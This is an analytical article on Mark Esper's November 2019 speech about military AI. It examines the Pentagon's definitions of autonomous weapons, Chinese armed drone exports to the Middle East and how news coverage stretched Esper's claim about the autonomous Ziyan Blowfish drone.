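# Mark Esper's November 2019 speech on artificial intelligence and Chinese armed drone exports

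## The speech of 5 November 2019 and its setting

On 5 November 2019 Mark Esper, then the United States secretary of defense, spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) and war at a public conference in Washington. Most of the speech concerned the Pentagon's plans for AI and its rivalry with China and Russia. Two consecutive sentences concerned Chinese drones. Esper said first that the Chinese government was exporting advanced military drones to the Middle East, and then that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous. News reports combined the two claims and named a particular aircraft, the Ziyan Blowfish, which Esper had not mentioned.

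Esper had taken the post that summer after serving as Secretary of the Army. He had fought in the 1991 Gulf War as an infantry officer. The 26-minute official video, DVIDS's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), shows him at a hotel on Capitol Hill and includes a discussion with one of his hosts.

### The commission, the Pentagon's AI office and the five principles

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to study what AI meant for American security, hosted the event. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Both still held those posts in July 2020, when they took part in the Brookings Institution's webinar *Reorienting National Security for the AI Era* (2020). The heads of some of the largest technology companies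 also sat on the commission, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Stronger Talent Needed in AI Race, Esper Says* (2019).

The commission had released its interim report the day before Esper spoke. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the report suggested spending faster on AI research, applying AI to national security, training and recruiting specialists, protecting the American lead in technology, and encouraging international cooperation. The commission was to send full recommendations to Congress later. The conference was the commission's first. Other speakers included Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, who proposed spending $100 billion on emerging technologies, and Kent Walker of Google, who said his company was eager to work more closely with the Pentagon.

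The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was responsible for bringing AI into use across the department. Esper said this work covered predictive maintenance (forecasting which parts will fail), cyber defence and "more complex applications, like joint warfighting".

The ethics of all this were topical. On 31 October, five days before the speech, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, had voted unanimously to recommend five principles for military AI, in combat and outside it. AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Pentagon adopted its version on 21 February 2020, and the wording now appears in Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023):

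- Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI is used to do.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant people understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data and design.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system exists.
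- Governable: systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch off one that misbehaves.

None of the five principles forbids a weapon that chooses its own targets. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

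### What the Pentagon means by an autonomous weapon

"Full autonomy" can describe anything from a drone that lands itself to a weapon that decides whom to kill. The Pentagon has had a definition of autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. That version, which was in force when Esper spoke, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage [attack] targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time.

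The difference between a semi-autonomous and an autonomous weapon depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. It may still find and track candidates, rank those already selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact. A drone that flew to an area unaided, showed its operator a vehicle, received approval and then homed in on that vehicle by itself would still be semi-autonomous. The directive also covers operator-supervised weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. The Pentagon counts these as autonomous.

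The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each decision to fire, though people often read it that way. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, explains that the rule does not require constant control of a weapon, and that a human in the loop corresponds roughly to the semi-autonomous category alone. A commander might exercise judgment much earlier, by deciding where to release a weapon, for how long and against what.

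The approval rules also show that the directive does not ban machines from selecting targets, since a ban would leave officials nothing to approve. Under the 2023 text, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before they enter service. Some are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that strike equipment rather than people to defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attack. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

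Horowitz also called the January 2023 revision "not a major policy change", and Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty to restrict such weapons, agreed that it preserved the 2012 definition. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, noted that the central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition. American diplomats argued in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. In June 2026, a Senate committee tried to make the phrase more specific with a draft law requiring human supervision, a means of stopping an attack and a fail-safe return to manual control.

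On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has published a new version. The January 2023 version was still the latest when Liang wrote in summer 2026.

### The speech in order

The official transcript, the Department of Defense's *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the Gulf War. Esper recalled that his division, the 101st Airborne, moved three brigades more than 350 miles in 96 hours. He said the war was the proving ground for laser-guided bombs, stealth aircraft and the first widespread use of GPS, and that it made the best Soviet technology obsolete. He added that America's adversaries noticed and had been trying to catch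 up ever since.

His evidence that they were succeeding came from eastern Ukraine. On 11 July 2014, Ukrainian battalions were preparing an offensive about five miles from the Russian border when they heard Russian drones overhead. Cyberattacks hit their command and communication systems, and then artillery fell on them. Within minutes, by Esper's account, dozens of soldiers were dead, hundreds were wounded and most of their armoured vehicles were destroyed. Esper did not claim that AI played any part in the attack.

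Esper then made his main claim, that the first country to master AI would hold "a decisive advantage on the battlefield" for a very long time. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy ranked China first among America's rivals and Russia second, and Beijing intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its armed forces were moving aggressively to deploy autonomous vehicles. Esper said the United States had to convert an existing military to new systems, while China believed it could "leapfrog our current technology" and go straight to the next generation. His example was cheap, long-range, uncrewed submarines, which Beijing saw as a cost-effective answer to American naval power.

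Esper next said that the Chinese government was "already exporting some of the most advanced military aerial drones to the Middle East" and was preparing to export "next generation stealth UAVs" (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones) once those were ready. He added that Chinese weapons manufacturers were selling "drones advertised as capable of full autonomy", including "the ability to conduct lethal ...".

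Esper made two separate claims, and in neither did he say that a fully autonomous Chinese drone was in the Middle East. In the first, he said that the Chinese government was exporting advanced military drones to the Middle East. He did not call those drones autonomous, and he mentioned stealth drones only as a forecast. In the second, he said that manufacturers had drones on sale, but he gave no buyer or region and did not mention any delivery. He named no drone model anywhere in the speech and cited no source for either claim.

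The second sentence describes only how the drones were advertised, so it could be true whatever they can do. It is also unclear whether the advertised ability counts as full autonomy under the Pentagon's own definition, because a drone that flies itself to a target and destroys it may be semi-autonomous if a person chose the target. Esper did not say whether a person or the drone would choose it.

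He turned next to China's use of AI at home, describing a "21st century surveillance state" and the systematic repression of more than a million Muslim Uyghurs. He criticised foreign companies that were "inadvertently or tacitly" supplying the technology or research behind it, and warned allies that Chinese 5G networks would endanger intelligence sharing. He spoke more briefly about Russia, saying that Moscow regarded AI as the key to supremacy, had already used new technologies against democracies, and would probably bring more AI into current and future combat zones.

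The American plan, by contrast, was to use AI lawfully and be recognised as "the world leader in military ethics". Esper wanted to pool the military's data in the cloud and deliver AI to troops in the field. He complained that Congress was funding the government through a continuing resolution, a stopgap that mostly holds spending at the previous year's level. He said this slowed AI development while adversaries moved ahead quickly.

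Esper closed by appealing to the audience. Some in the private sector had concerns about working with the military on AI, and he acknowledged that American companies, unlike those in some other countries, could choose their customers. But he argued that militaries would use AI regardless, and that the real question was whether authoritarian governments would dominate it. He asked for the same effort that Detroit's factories had made in the Second World War and that had followed the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957.

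### The discussion with Katharina McFarland

Katharina McFarland, one of the commissioners, then questioned him, and his answers were looser than the prepared text. He was "very pleased" with the Defense Innovation Board's work. He thought it reaffirmed principles the Pentagon had long applied to other systems, which suggests he did not expect it to change much.

Esper's most concrete example of AI in combat was a tank. At present, the crew scan the battlefield and call out enemy targets, with some help from sensors. Esper asked the audience to imagine AI that constantly scans the horizon and, within milliseconds, distinguishes a civilian truck from an enemy vehicle and a tank from a fighting vehicle, detects which one has its turret pointed at the crew, and identifies the immediate threat. The AI could also turn the gun, but "the man in the loop" would decide whether to pull the trigger.

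That is a human in the loop in the strict sense, which is more than Directive 3000.09 requires. Under the Pentagon's definitions, Esper's tank would be semi-autonomous, provided that the person chooses the target rather than just confirming the software's choice. It is harder to say how much choice remains once the machine has sorted the targets and aimed the gun in milliseconds, and neither Esper nor McFarland raised that question.

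Asked about the Pentagon's bureaucracy, Esper ranked AI "at number one" among the key technologies, ahead of directed energy (lasers and similar weapons) and hypersonic missiles, because AI would help operate and maintain those too. A few minutes later he ranked people first. The Pentagon was competing with industry and think tanks for a small pool of specialists and could not match private salaries. He admitted that on talent "we're still working in a industrial age system", and that rules from both Congress and the executive branch held it back.

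Esper ended by asking for help and urging his listeners to believe American warnings about China. He said he had been telling European allies not to dismiss those warnings as "scaremongering". "We've been asleep at the switch now for quite some time," he said. He offered no further evidence for the warnings at that point, so his appeal depends on how well his individual claims hold up.

### "We have to get there first"

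Esper justified nearly everything he asked for by citing the race with China and Russia. His argument holds only if one country will reach some decisive point in AI before the others, and the others will then be unable to catch up for many years.

Esper never said what the decisive point was. He spoke of the "end state" and of getting "there", but he also said that AI "runs through everything we do", from repairing vehicles to auditing the department's books. If so, a country could lead in one use and trail in another, and it might be hard to say which country had reached the end state first.

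Esper supported his claim of a lasting advantage with historical examples. He did not compare American and Chinese capabilities or explain what would stop a rival from copying the leader. The Gulf War partly supports him, since by his account Russia took until 2014, 23 years later, to surprise the world with how far it had come. But it also shows rivals catching up, and the enemy that American technology crushed in 1991 was Iraq, which was not a great power. Space is a worse example, because the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the United States, by Esper's account, still went on to dominate. He seems to have noticed the difficulty as he spoke, because he asked the audience to "set aside Sputnik".

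His remark about leapfrogging points to the same conclusion. If China can skip a generation of technology because it has less old equipment to convert, then adopting technology early can be a disadvantage.

The tank example does at least show how AI might win a battle, because the side that identifies a threat sooner shoots sooner. That advantage shrinks once the enemy's tanks have similar software. The best argument for a lasting lead is probably that AI may speed up the development of better AI, so that a small lead grows, but Esper did not make this argument.

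In the discussion, Esper made a more modest claim, that America had to get there first "and then maintain that lead", which would take "continuing investment". This is much easier to accept, and it is enough to justify steady budgets, better hiring and closer work with industry. It also differs from his stronger claim because it makes the lead depend on continued spending, not just on getting there first.

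The stronger version is still used in Washington. In the June 2026 memorandum, President Trump promised to "secure a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and accused America's competitors of deploying AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Nearly seven years after Esper's speech, the lasting advantage was still a goal, and the White House explained no more than he had about what would make it last.

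## Chinese armed drone exports to the Middle East

The trade Esper described in his first claim was already several years old. Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Egypt and Jordan had all bought Chinese armed drones before he spoke, and all but Jordan had reportedly used them in combat. It is less clear whether these drones were among "the most advanced", and none of the stealth exports he forecast had become publicly known by early December 2026.

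### The aircraft and their makers

Most of the drones were CH-4s and Wing Loongs. China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned space and defence group, makes the CH-4. The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), also state-owned, makes the Wing Loong and builds fighter jets for the Chinese armed forces. Both drones are medium-altitude long-endurance models, large aircraft that can circle over an area for many hours. According to Madhavan's *The Sky's the Limit* (April 2025), the CH-4B weighs up to 1,330 kg at take-off, carries 345 kg and can fly for 40 hours. The Wing Loong II weighs up to 4,200 kg, carries 480 kg and can fly for 32 hours.

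The manufacturers are state-owned, so Esper could fairly say that the Chinese government was exporting the drones. *Wings Along the BRI* (Alden, Krol et al., 2020) notes that arms exports need official approval and that the state may help its companies win contracts. It also acknowledges that the links between the companies' business and Beijing's foreign policy are hard to determine.

People fly these drones from the ground. The Wing Loong communicates with its ground station by satellite, so its operators can be far away. An autopilot can hold a course, and a laser-guided missile steers itself to the spot that a laser marks. But a person picks the target and decides to fire, so the CH-4 and Wing Loong were not autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definitions. *The Drone Dealer* (Binder, 2021) described armed drones that choose their own targets as a coming generation.

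### Orders and deliveries

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) keeps a widely used database of arms transfers. Alden et al. and Madhavan both used it, five years apart, and reported different numbers of Chinese drones for the main Middle Eastern buyers.

| Buyer | Alden and colleagues, May 2020 | Madhavan, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 70 | 85 |
| Egypt | 60 | 42 |
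| UAE | 40 | 50 |
| Iraq | 12 | 20 |
| Jordan | 6 | 6 |

All of these are orders, which can be delayed or reduced. Alden and colleagues call the buyers recipients and write that Saudi Arabia "has imported" 70 drones, but their breakdown by model shows that 70 is the number ordered: five CH-4s and 15 Wing Loong Is in 2014, and 50 Wing Loong IIs in 2017.

The figures for Egypt probably differ because Madhavan counted only drones that can carry and release weapons, while the higher figure includes 18 ASN-209s, a much smaller drone with a range of 200 km. Without them, the total is exactly 42. Neither source explains the other differences, which may come from later orders or from revisions to the database.

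*Uninhabited Middle East*, a 2026 study by the IISS, a London think tank, often gives only minimum fleet sizes. For the UAE, it lists at least nine Wing Loong Is and at least three Wing Loong IIs, while Alden and colleagues give 25 and 15. For Saudi Arabia, it lists at least 12 CH-4s, while Alden and colleagues give five. The size of these fleets is therefore quite uncertain.

Chinese armed drones clearly reached the Middle East. Janes (2020), a defence intelligence company, reported that drones of this class had entered service in Egypt, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Janes also noted that the Pentagon, in its 2019 annual report on the Chinese military, had called such drones a key source of growth in China's arms exports. Esper's department had therefore already published a claim similar to his.

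Drones in service are better evidence of exports than announcements. Alden and colleagues wrote that CASC was producing CH-4s at a factory in Saudi Arabia under a 2017 deal, but according to IISS, the factory seemingly never materialised.

### Combat use and performance

Binder reported that the first successful strike by a Chinese-made armed drone took place in 2015 at Ramadi, an Iraqi city that Islamic State had just captured. Iraq's defence ministry released a video of the operation, which showed an apparently Chinese adviser watching beside senior Iraqi officers. By 2018 the Iraqi army had used CH-4s for at least 260 strikes on Islamic State, according to Chinese media cited in *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft* (Ehret, 2018), though China had an interest in making its drones look effective.

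Ehret also mentioned reports that the Emirati military had targeted a rebel leader in Yemen with a Chinese drone. This was probably the killing of Saleh al-Sammad, a Houthi leader, in April 2018. But Alden and colleagues attribute that strike to Saudi Arabia, which was fighting on the same side as the UAE, and write that a Chinese Wing Loong II drone fired a Chinese laser-guided missile.

Egypt used Wing Loong IIs against militants in northern Sinai. The UAE sent some of its own to Libya, where they carried out more than 800 strikes against the UN-backed government, according to a 2021 account by Binder. Some of those strikes may have come after Esper's speech.

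The drones' record was mixed, however. Jordan acquired six CH-4Bs in 2016 and put all six up for sale in July 2019, four months before the speech, because of performance problems. Alden and colleagues also cite an American government report that Iraq had only one working CH-4B out of more than ten. Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher, told Binder that the Houthis shot down a Saudi CH-4 because it had to fly low to get a clear picture.

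Chinese drones were also slower than American ones and flew lower. The sources conflict on endurance. Binder wrote that Chinese drones spent less time in the air than American drones, while Alden and colleagues wrote that they flew almost twice as long. The Wing Loong II may have been the most advanced armed drone that a Gulf state could easily buy in 2019, but Esper's wording suggests a stronger claim.

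### Why buyers turned to China

Price was part of the reason Middle Eastern countries bought Chinese armed drones. Madhavan puts the CH-4 and Wing Loong II at $1–2 million each, against $4 million for the American Predator and $16 million for its successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. These are rough estimates, since drones usually come as part of a package. Chinese sellers reportedly also accept instalments, or payment in commodities such as minerals.

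Chinese sellers also attached fewer conditions. Vuk Vuksanovic, a former Serbian diplomat, told Binder that for the Chinese "the most important thing is that the price is being paid", and that they do not interfere in how customers use the drones. But Brendan Mulvaney, who directed a US Air Force institute that studies Chinese aerospace, said that the vast majority of China's agreements require technical data to go back to China. The Chinese military has not fought a war since 1979 and can learn a lot from data on its customers' wars.

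These countries probably bought Chinese drones mainly because the United States would not sell them armed ones. Ehret noted that even Jordan, a solid American ally, had been unable to buy them. The UAE did buy Predators in 2013, but only a version that could not carry weapons. It had first ordered Wing Loongs earlier, in about 2010 according to IISS or 2011 according to Alden and colleagues. The general American refusal may explain that order, but the Predator sale cannot, although Madhavan presents the Wing Loong purchase as a response to it.

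Esper mentioned none of this, although American policy had helped to create the market he was warning about.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The American refusal rested largely on the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement dating from 1987 in which 35 states limit exports of missiles and related technology that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. China is not a member. The regime's strictest class, Category I, covers complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" such exports (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*).

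The thresholds apply whether or not an aircraft is designed to return. A Reaper can carry well over 500 kg and fly much farther than 300 km, so for export purposes it counted as a large missile.

China probably gained by staying outside the regime, as Alden and colleagues argue, but membership might not have stopped these sales. According to published figures, the CH-4 and both Wing Loongs carry less than 500 kg. The CH-9, a newer CASC export model, has a weapons load of 490 kg, according to Zhao (2026) in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*. Drones below the 500 kg payload threshold can fall into Category II, where governments have more discretion. However, the regime also considers whether an aircraft could carry a heavier load over a shorter distance, so the published figures alone do not determine a drone's category.

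The United States has loosened its interpretation of the rules several times. In April 2018 the Trump administration lifted some restrictions for allies, citing competition from Chinese "knockoffs". In July 2020 it decided to treat selected Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 km/h as Category II, according to a White House statement reported by BSS/Xinhua. This removed the presumption of denial for drones like the Reaper. The Biden administration kept the change.

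In September 2025, during Trump's second term, the State Department went further and began reviewing drone exports as it does fighter aircraft exports. Reuters (2025) reported that this would let Washington sidestep the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. An American official told Reuters the aim was to become the leading supplier of drones "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, which favours more radical reform, called the change the latest in a series of modest efforts.

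Sales to the Gulf have been slow to follow:

- **UAE:** In November 2020 the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (2020) notified Congress of a possible sale of up to 18 weapons-ready MQ-9Bs for $2.97 billion. IISS reports that the UAE has received unarmed MQ-9s and was still negotiating for the armed MQ-9B. In January 2026 the manufacturer signed a memorandum with an Emirati company on possible joint production, as announced in General Atomics' *GA-ASI and Calidus Sign MOU To Collaborate on Co-Production* (2026).
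- **Qatar:** In May 2025 Qatar signed for eight MQ-9Bs, at a cost of almost $2 billion. Breaking Defense had described this as the first sale of the type to the Middle East. The deal came four months before the latest change in the rules, so it did not depend on it.
- **Saudi Arabia:** In May 2025 Breaking Defense reported a possible package of "as many as" 200 drones. By November the figure was up to 130 MQ-9Bs, and talks were continuing, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia*.

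### The regional market in 2025 and 2026

China has lost share of the Gulf drone market, mainly to Turkey. IISS lists Emirati deals for 60 Bayraktar TB2s in about 2022 and 60 of the larger Akıncı in about 2023, both from the Turkish company Baykar. Saudi Arabia agreed to buy 60 TB2s and an unknown number of Akıncıs, and Kuwait also chose the TB2. Together, these deals cover at least 180 Turkish drones since 2022.

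The only Chinese entries since 2020 in the IISS list are a reported three CH-4s for Oman, a reported Saudi purchase of the Wing Loong 10B, and a light drone for the UAE. IISS gives no quantities for the last two and mixes completed deals with contracts that have only been signed, so its list can't be used to calculate market share.

Local production is also growing. In November 2023 the UAE ordered 100 Reach-S drones from EDGE, its national arms company. EDGE later said it would supply a cheaper model, the Jeer, instead. At $499,000 each, the Jeer would undercut even the estimated price of a CH-4. IISS doubts whether Gulf companies can deliver more complex aircraft. Saudi Arabia plans to carry out up to 70% of its Akıncı production at home.

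Israel makes the region's most advanced drones and supplies its own forces. It has sold drones in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America, but none of the Gulf purchases that IISS lists came from Israel.

IISS attributes the shift to buyers' disappointment with the earlier Chinese drones and their wish to avoid depending on one supplier. Some of the older Chinese aircraft now appear to be in Libya and Sudan. Esper's warning thus came when China's position in the Gulf was near its height. China still supplies drones there, but buyers now have good alternatives.

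### The forecast of stealth exports

Esper may have had the CH-7 in mind when he forecast exports of stealth drones. CASC had shown a full-scale mock-up of this jet drone at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018. The CH-7 has no tail and its wing blends into its body, which makes it harder for radar to detect. "We are convinced that with this product clients will quickly contact us," Shi Wen, the chief engineer of the CH series, told the news agency AFP. CASC planned the first flight for late 2019.

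The CH-7 first flew in December 2025, about six years late. The maker now presents it as a reconnaissance aircraft that can find targets for other weapons, and one of its engineers said it would eventually carry munitions itself, according to Zhao. On 3 December 2026, *China's Largest Publicly Disclosed Stealth Flying Wing Showcased At Zhuhai Airshow* (Trevithick, 2026) still treated foreign sales as only a possibility. Nobody else was offering a comparable drone on the open market, so the CH-7 could well attract buyers if China decides to sell it.

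China has a stealth strike drone, the GJ-11, but it serves China's own forces. Beijing publicised the drone's first live-fire strike in November 2026 (Newdick, 2026, *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*). AVIC has also shown a model of a small stealth fighter with an uncrewed version, apparently for export, but it is still only a concept.

Seven years after the speech, no export of a Chinese stealth combat drone was publicly known. A secret sale is possible, since Shi declined to name CASC's customers in 2018, but it seems unlikely while the CH-7 cannot yet carry weapons. Esper gave no date, so his forecast could still come true. The CH-7 was much further from ready in 2019 than its maker had suggested.

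## The claim about fully autonomous drones and the Ziyan Blowfish

There is much less evidence for Esper's second claim, about drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", than for his first. The public evidence concerns one small aircraft, the Blowfish, and comes mostly from its maker, Zhuhai Ziyan, a private company in southern China. The Blowfish is a helicopter drone that can carry guns or bombs. It weighs 38 kg, less than a hundredth as much as a Wing Loong II.

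### From an air show to the speech

At the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, Ziyan's overseas project director, Wu Xiaozhen, handed the news agency AFP a brochure for the Blowfish A2. She said the company could fit an AK-47 or a machine gun, "whatever the customer wants". Ehret's article for AFP adds that Abu Dhabi was already a customer and that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were in talks to buy the drone. These details probably came from Wu, since they appear between two of her quotations, but Ehret did not attribute them. Nothing in the article suggests that the Blowfish was autonomous.

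That idea came from Gregory Allen, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, which CNAS published on 6 February 2019, Allen wrote that Chinese manufacturers were already selling armed drones with "significant amounts of combat autonomy", and gave the Blowfish A2 as his example. He relied on the AFP article for the sales and on Ziyan's website for the drone's abilities. On the website, Ziyan claimed that the A2 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including "targeted precision strikes".

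Allen dated the Saudi and Pakistani talks to November 2019, nine months after his report came out. He evidently meant November 2018, the month of the AFP article. The mistake made old talks look current to anyone who read the report around the time of Esper's speech.

Allen went further in an interview with The Verge, a technology news site, saying that Ziyan advertised the A2 as capable of "full autonomy all the way up to targeted strikes" (Vincent, 2019, *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war*). "Full autonomy" is stronger than the wording Allen had quoted from Ziyan's website, and it may have been his own summary of the advertising.

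By November 2019 Allen was working in Esper's department, as chief of strategy and communications at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Several phrases in the speech closely match what he had said and written in February. The line on autonomy below comes from his interview, and the others from his report.

| Subject | Allen, February 2019 | Esper, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| State exports | "many of its most advanced military aerial drones" | "some of the most advanced military aerial drones" |
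| Stealth drones | "next generation stealth drones when those are available" | "next generation stealth UAVs when those come online" |
| Autonomy | "full autonomy all the way up to targeted strikes" | "full autonomy, including the ability to conduct lethal targeted strikes" |
| Submarines | "low-cost, long-range, autonomous, and unmanned submarines" | "low cost, long-range, autonomous and unmanned submarines" |
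| Skipping a generation | "leapfrog development" | "leapfrog our current technology" |
| Xi Jinping on China's place in AI research | "marches in the front ranks" | "marches in the front ranks" |

Some of these matches are weak evidence, because Chinese officials often talked about leapfrogging and any speechwriter could have used the published translation of the words of Xi, China's president. The submarine passages are harder to explain as coincidence, because they use the same four adjectives in the same order. Both texts also discuss state exports, then future stealth drones, then what "Chinese weapons manufacturers" were selling. Probably either whoever drafted the speech worked from Allen's report, or Allen helped write the speech. Esper did not credit Allen in the Department of Defense transcript, so this is an inference from the wording.

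If the inference is right, Esper's claim about autonomous drones rested on a company's website and Allen's description of it. Esper may also have seen secret intelligence, but nothing he said about these drones went beyond the public material. He also left out Allen's caveat that many current drones were "primarily remotely operated". Including it would have made it harder for reporters to merge Esper's two claims.

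### The aircraft

Most of the published figures come from Ziyan. *Oddly shaped Chinese combat-ready helicopter drone popular in international market* (2019), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, lists the A2 as 1.87 metres long, with a top speed of 130 km/h. Its maximum take-off weight of 38 kg includes up to 12 kg of payload, which can be radar, jamming equipment, guns or bombs. A company video showed the drone dropping four bombs that exploded a few metres above the target. Ziyan suggested that the Chinese army could issue the A2 to basic combat units for scouting and quick attacks, a much more modest role than that of the large drones in Esper's first claim.

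The A3 followed in 2019. It also weighs 38 kg but carries 15 kg of weapons and flies for 90 minutes, according to *MAKS 2019*, a short report from a Moscow air show (Genty-Boudry, 2019). The weapon options include small rockets, machine guns and a set of eight tubes for dropping mortar shells. Army Recognition instead gives a weight of 12 kg and a flight time of up to 60 minutes. The 12 kg may be the empty weight, since an aircraft carrying 15 kg of weapons must weigh more than that in total.

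The Chinese state's role is less clear. Army Recognition's *AAD 2018* (2018) described an earlier, bomb-carrying Blowfish at a South African arms fair and credited its design and manufacture to CATIC, a state-owned aviation exporter. CATIC may only have been marketing it for Ziyan. Even so, CATIC's presence makes it harder to separate the government exports in Esper's first claim from the manufacturers' sales in his second.

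### Flying by itself and choosing a target

Ziyan gave a fuller account of the drones' autonomy in a statement to the same newspaper in May 2019. According to Global Times' *Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks* (2019), an operator pushes one button and up to ten drones take off, form a swarm and fly to "their designated target" without colliding. "Once they receive an order to attack", they engage the target autonomously and in coordination, then fly home and land. The swarm can mix drones that drop mortar shells with others that fire grenades or crash into the target.

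Most of this is autonomy in flight, which doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Allen himself later wrote in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that autonomy in guidance and navigation is irrelevant to the Pentagon's directive.

According to Army Recognition, Blowfish A3 drones keep formation by communicating with one another, so they can stay together and avoid collisions even if they lose the signal from the ground. This could help a swarm survive jamming, but it does not mean the drones can decide what to attack.

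Ziyan also advertised software that detects, identifies and tracks moving targets and calculates their speed and path. These functions are closer to a decision to fire, but a semi-autonomous weapon may perform all of them too, as long as a person selects the target.

The order to attack does not settle whether the Blowfish is fully autonomous, because that depends on how specific the target is. If an operator picks out a particular truck and orders the swarm to destroy it, the Blowfish is semi-autonomous, even if the drones aim, time their shots and divide up the work by themselves. But if the "designated target" is a village, and the drones choose whom to shoot there, the order merely activates an autonomous weapon. Ziyan's wording fits the truck better, since the drones engage "the target" they were sent to. The company did not say who designates the target or how precisely.

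The Israeli Harpy is a much clearer case of an autonomous weapon, and its maker openly describes it as one. In autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for a signal that matches its library of enemy radars, and attacks the source without the operator choosing the particular radar. Ziyan's statement doesn't describe any comparable capability. Israel has exported the Harpy to several countries, including China, so autonomous weapons were on the market well before the Blowfish.

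The Blowfish's small size does not rule out autonomy either. Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* pointed out that an indiscriminate weapon is much easier to build than one that selects its targets carefully. Software that detects something roughly the size and temperature of a person is far simpler than software that can tell a civilian from a fighter. A drone that fires without human approval also doesn't need the secure, long-range radio link that such approval requires. Ziyan or a customer could perhaps have adapted an armed Blowfish to work this way, but there is no public evidence that either did.

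Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, reached a similar conclusion in *"AI weapons" in Chinese military innovation*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. She thought Esper "may have had in mind" a Ziyan product, but wrote that its capabilities could not be confirmed beyond the company's "marketing and self-description". She added that nobody can readily judge from a drone's appearance how autonomous it is. Even a photograph of a Blowfish in service would therefore reveal little about who chooses its targets.

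### How the coverage changed the claim

Esper did not say in his second claim where the drones were going. Defense One's *SecDef*, published the same day under the headline "China Is Exporting Killer Robots to the Mideast", named the Middle East. According to its opening sentence, China was exporting drones there "that it advertises as having lethal autonomy". The next sentence described drones "capable of taking life with little or no human oversight", without attributing that description to China's advertising.

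Defense One also mentioned the Blowfish A3 as an example of what Chinese companies were marketing, without claiming that Esper had named it. But it described the A3 using the same website text that Allen had quoted about the A2. It also cited Allen's paper and wrote that Ziyan "is negotiating" with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, although AFP had reported those talks a year earlier.

Other outlets also merged the two claims. Inside Defense's *China exporting lethal, autonomous weapons to Middle East, Esper warns* (2019) attributed the sale of the supposedly autonomous drones to the Chinese government, whereas Esper had attributed it to manufacturers. FlightGlobal went furthest, reporting on Esper's authority that China was exporting aircraft to the Middle East that were "capable of launching autonomous attacks". Further down, it acknowledged that it was unclear which drone he meant and that other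 media had pointed to the Blowfish A2.

FlightGlobal also reported that Esper had warned that China had no military ethics guidelines restricting AI in combat. That warning is not in his prepared speech, in which he praised American ethics and condemned China's "unethical use of AI" in surveillance but did not discuss Chinese rules for weapons. The warning may have been roughly right, since Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent to the Pentagon's directive. However, she also found no clear evidence that China's military was more eager than others to remove people from decisions.

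Breaking Defense read the sentence on autonomy more carefully, noting that Esper "clearly stressed the word 'advertised'", and took this as a sign that he was somewhat sceptical of the manufacturers' claims. But it made a different mistake when it contrasted the Chinese drones with "the kind of human oversight the US military insists on". The Pentagon did not require a person to approve each shot, and the American government opposed a broad ban on autonomous weapons, as the same article acknowledged.

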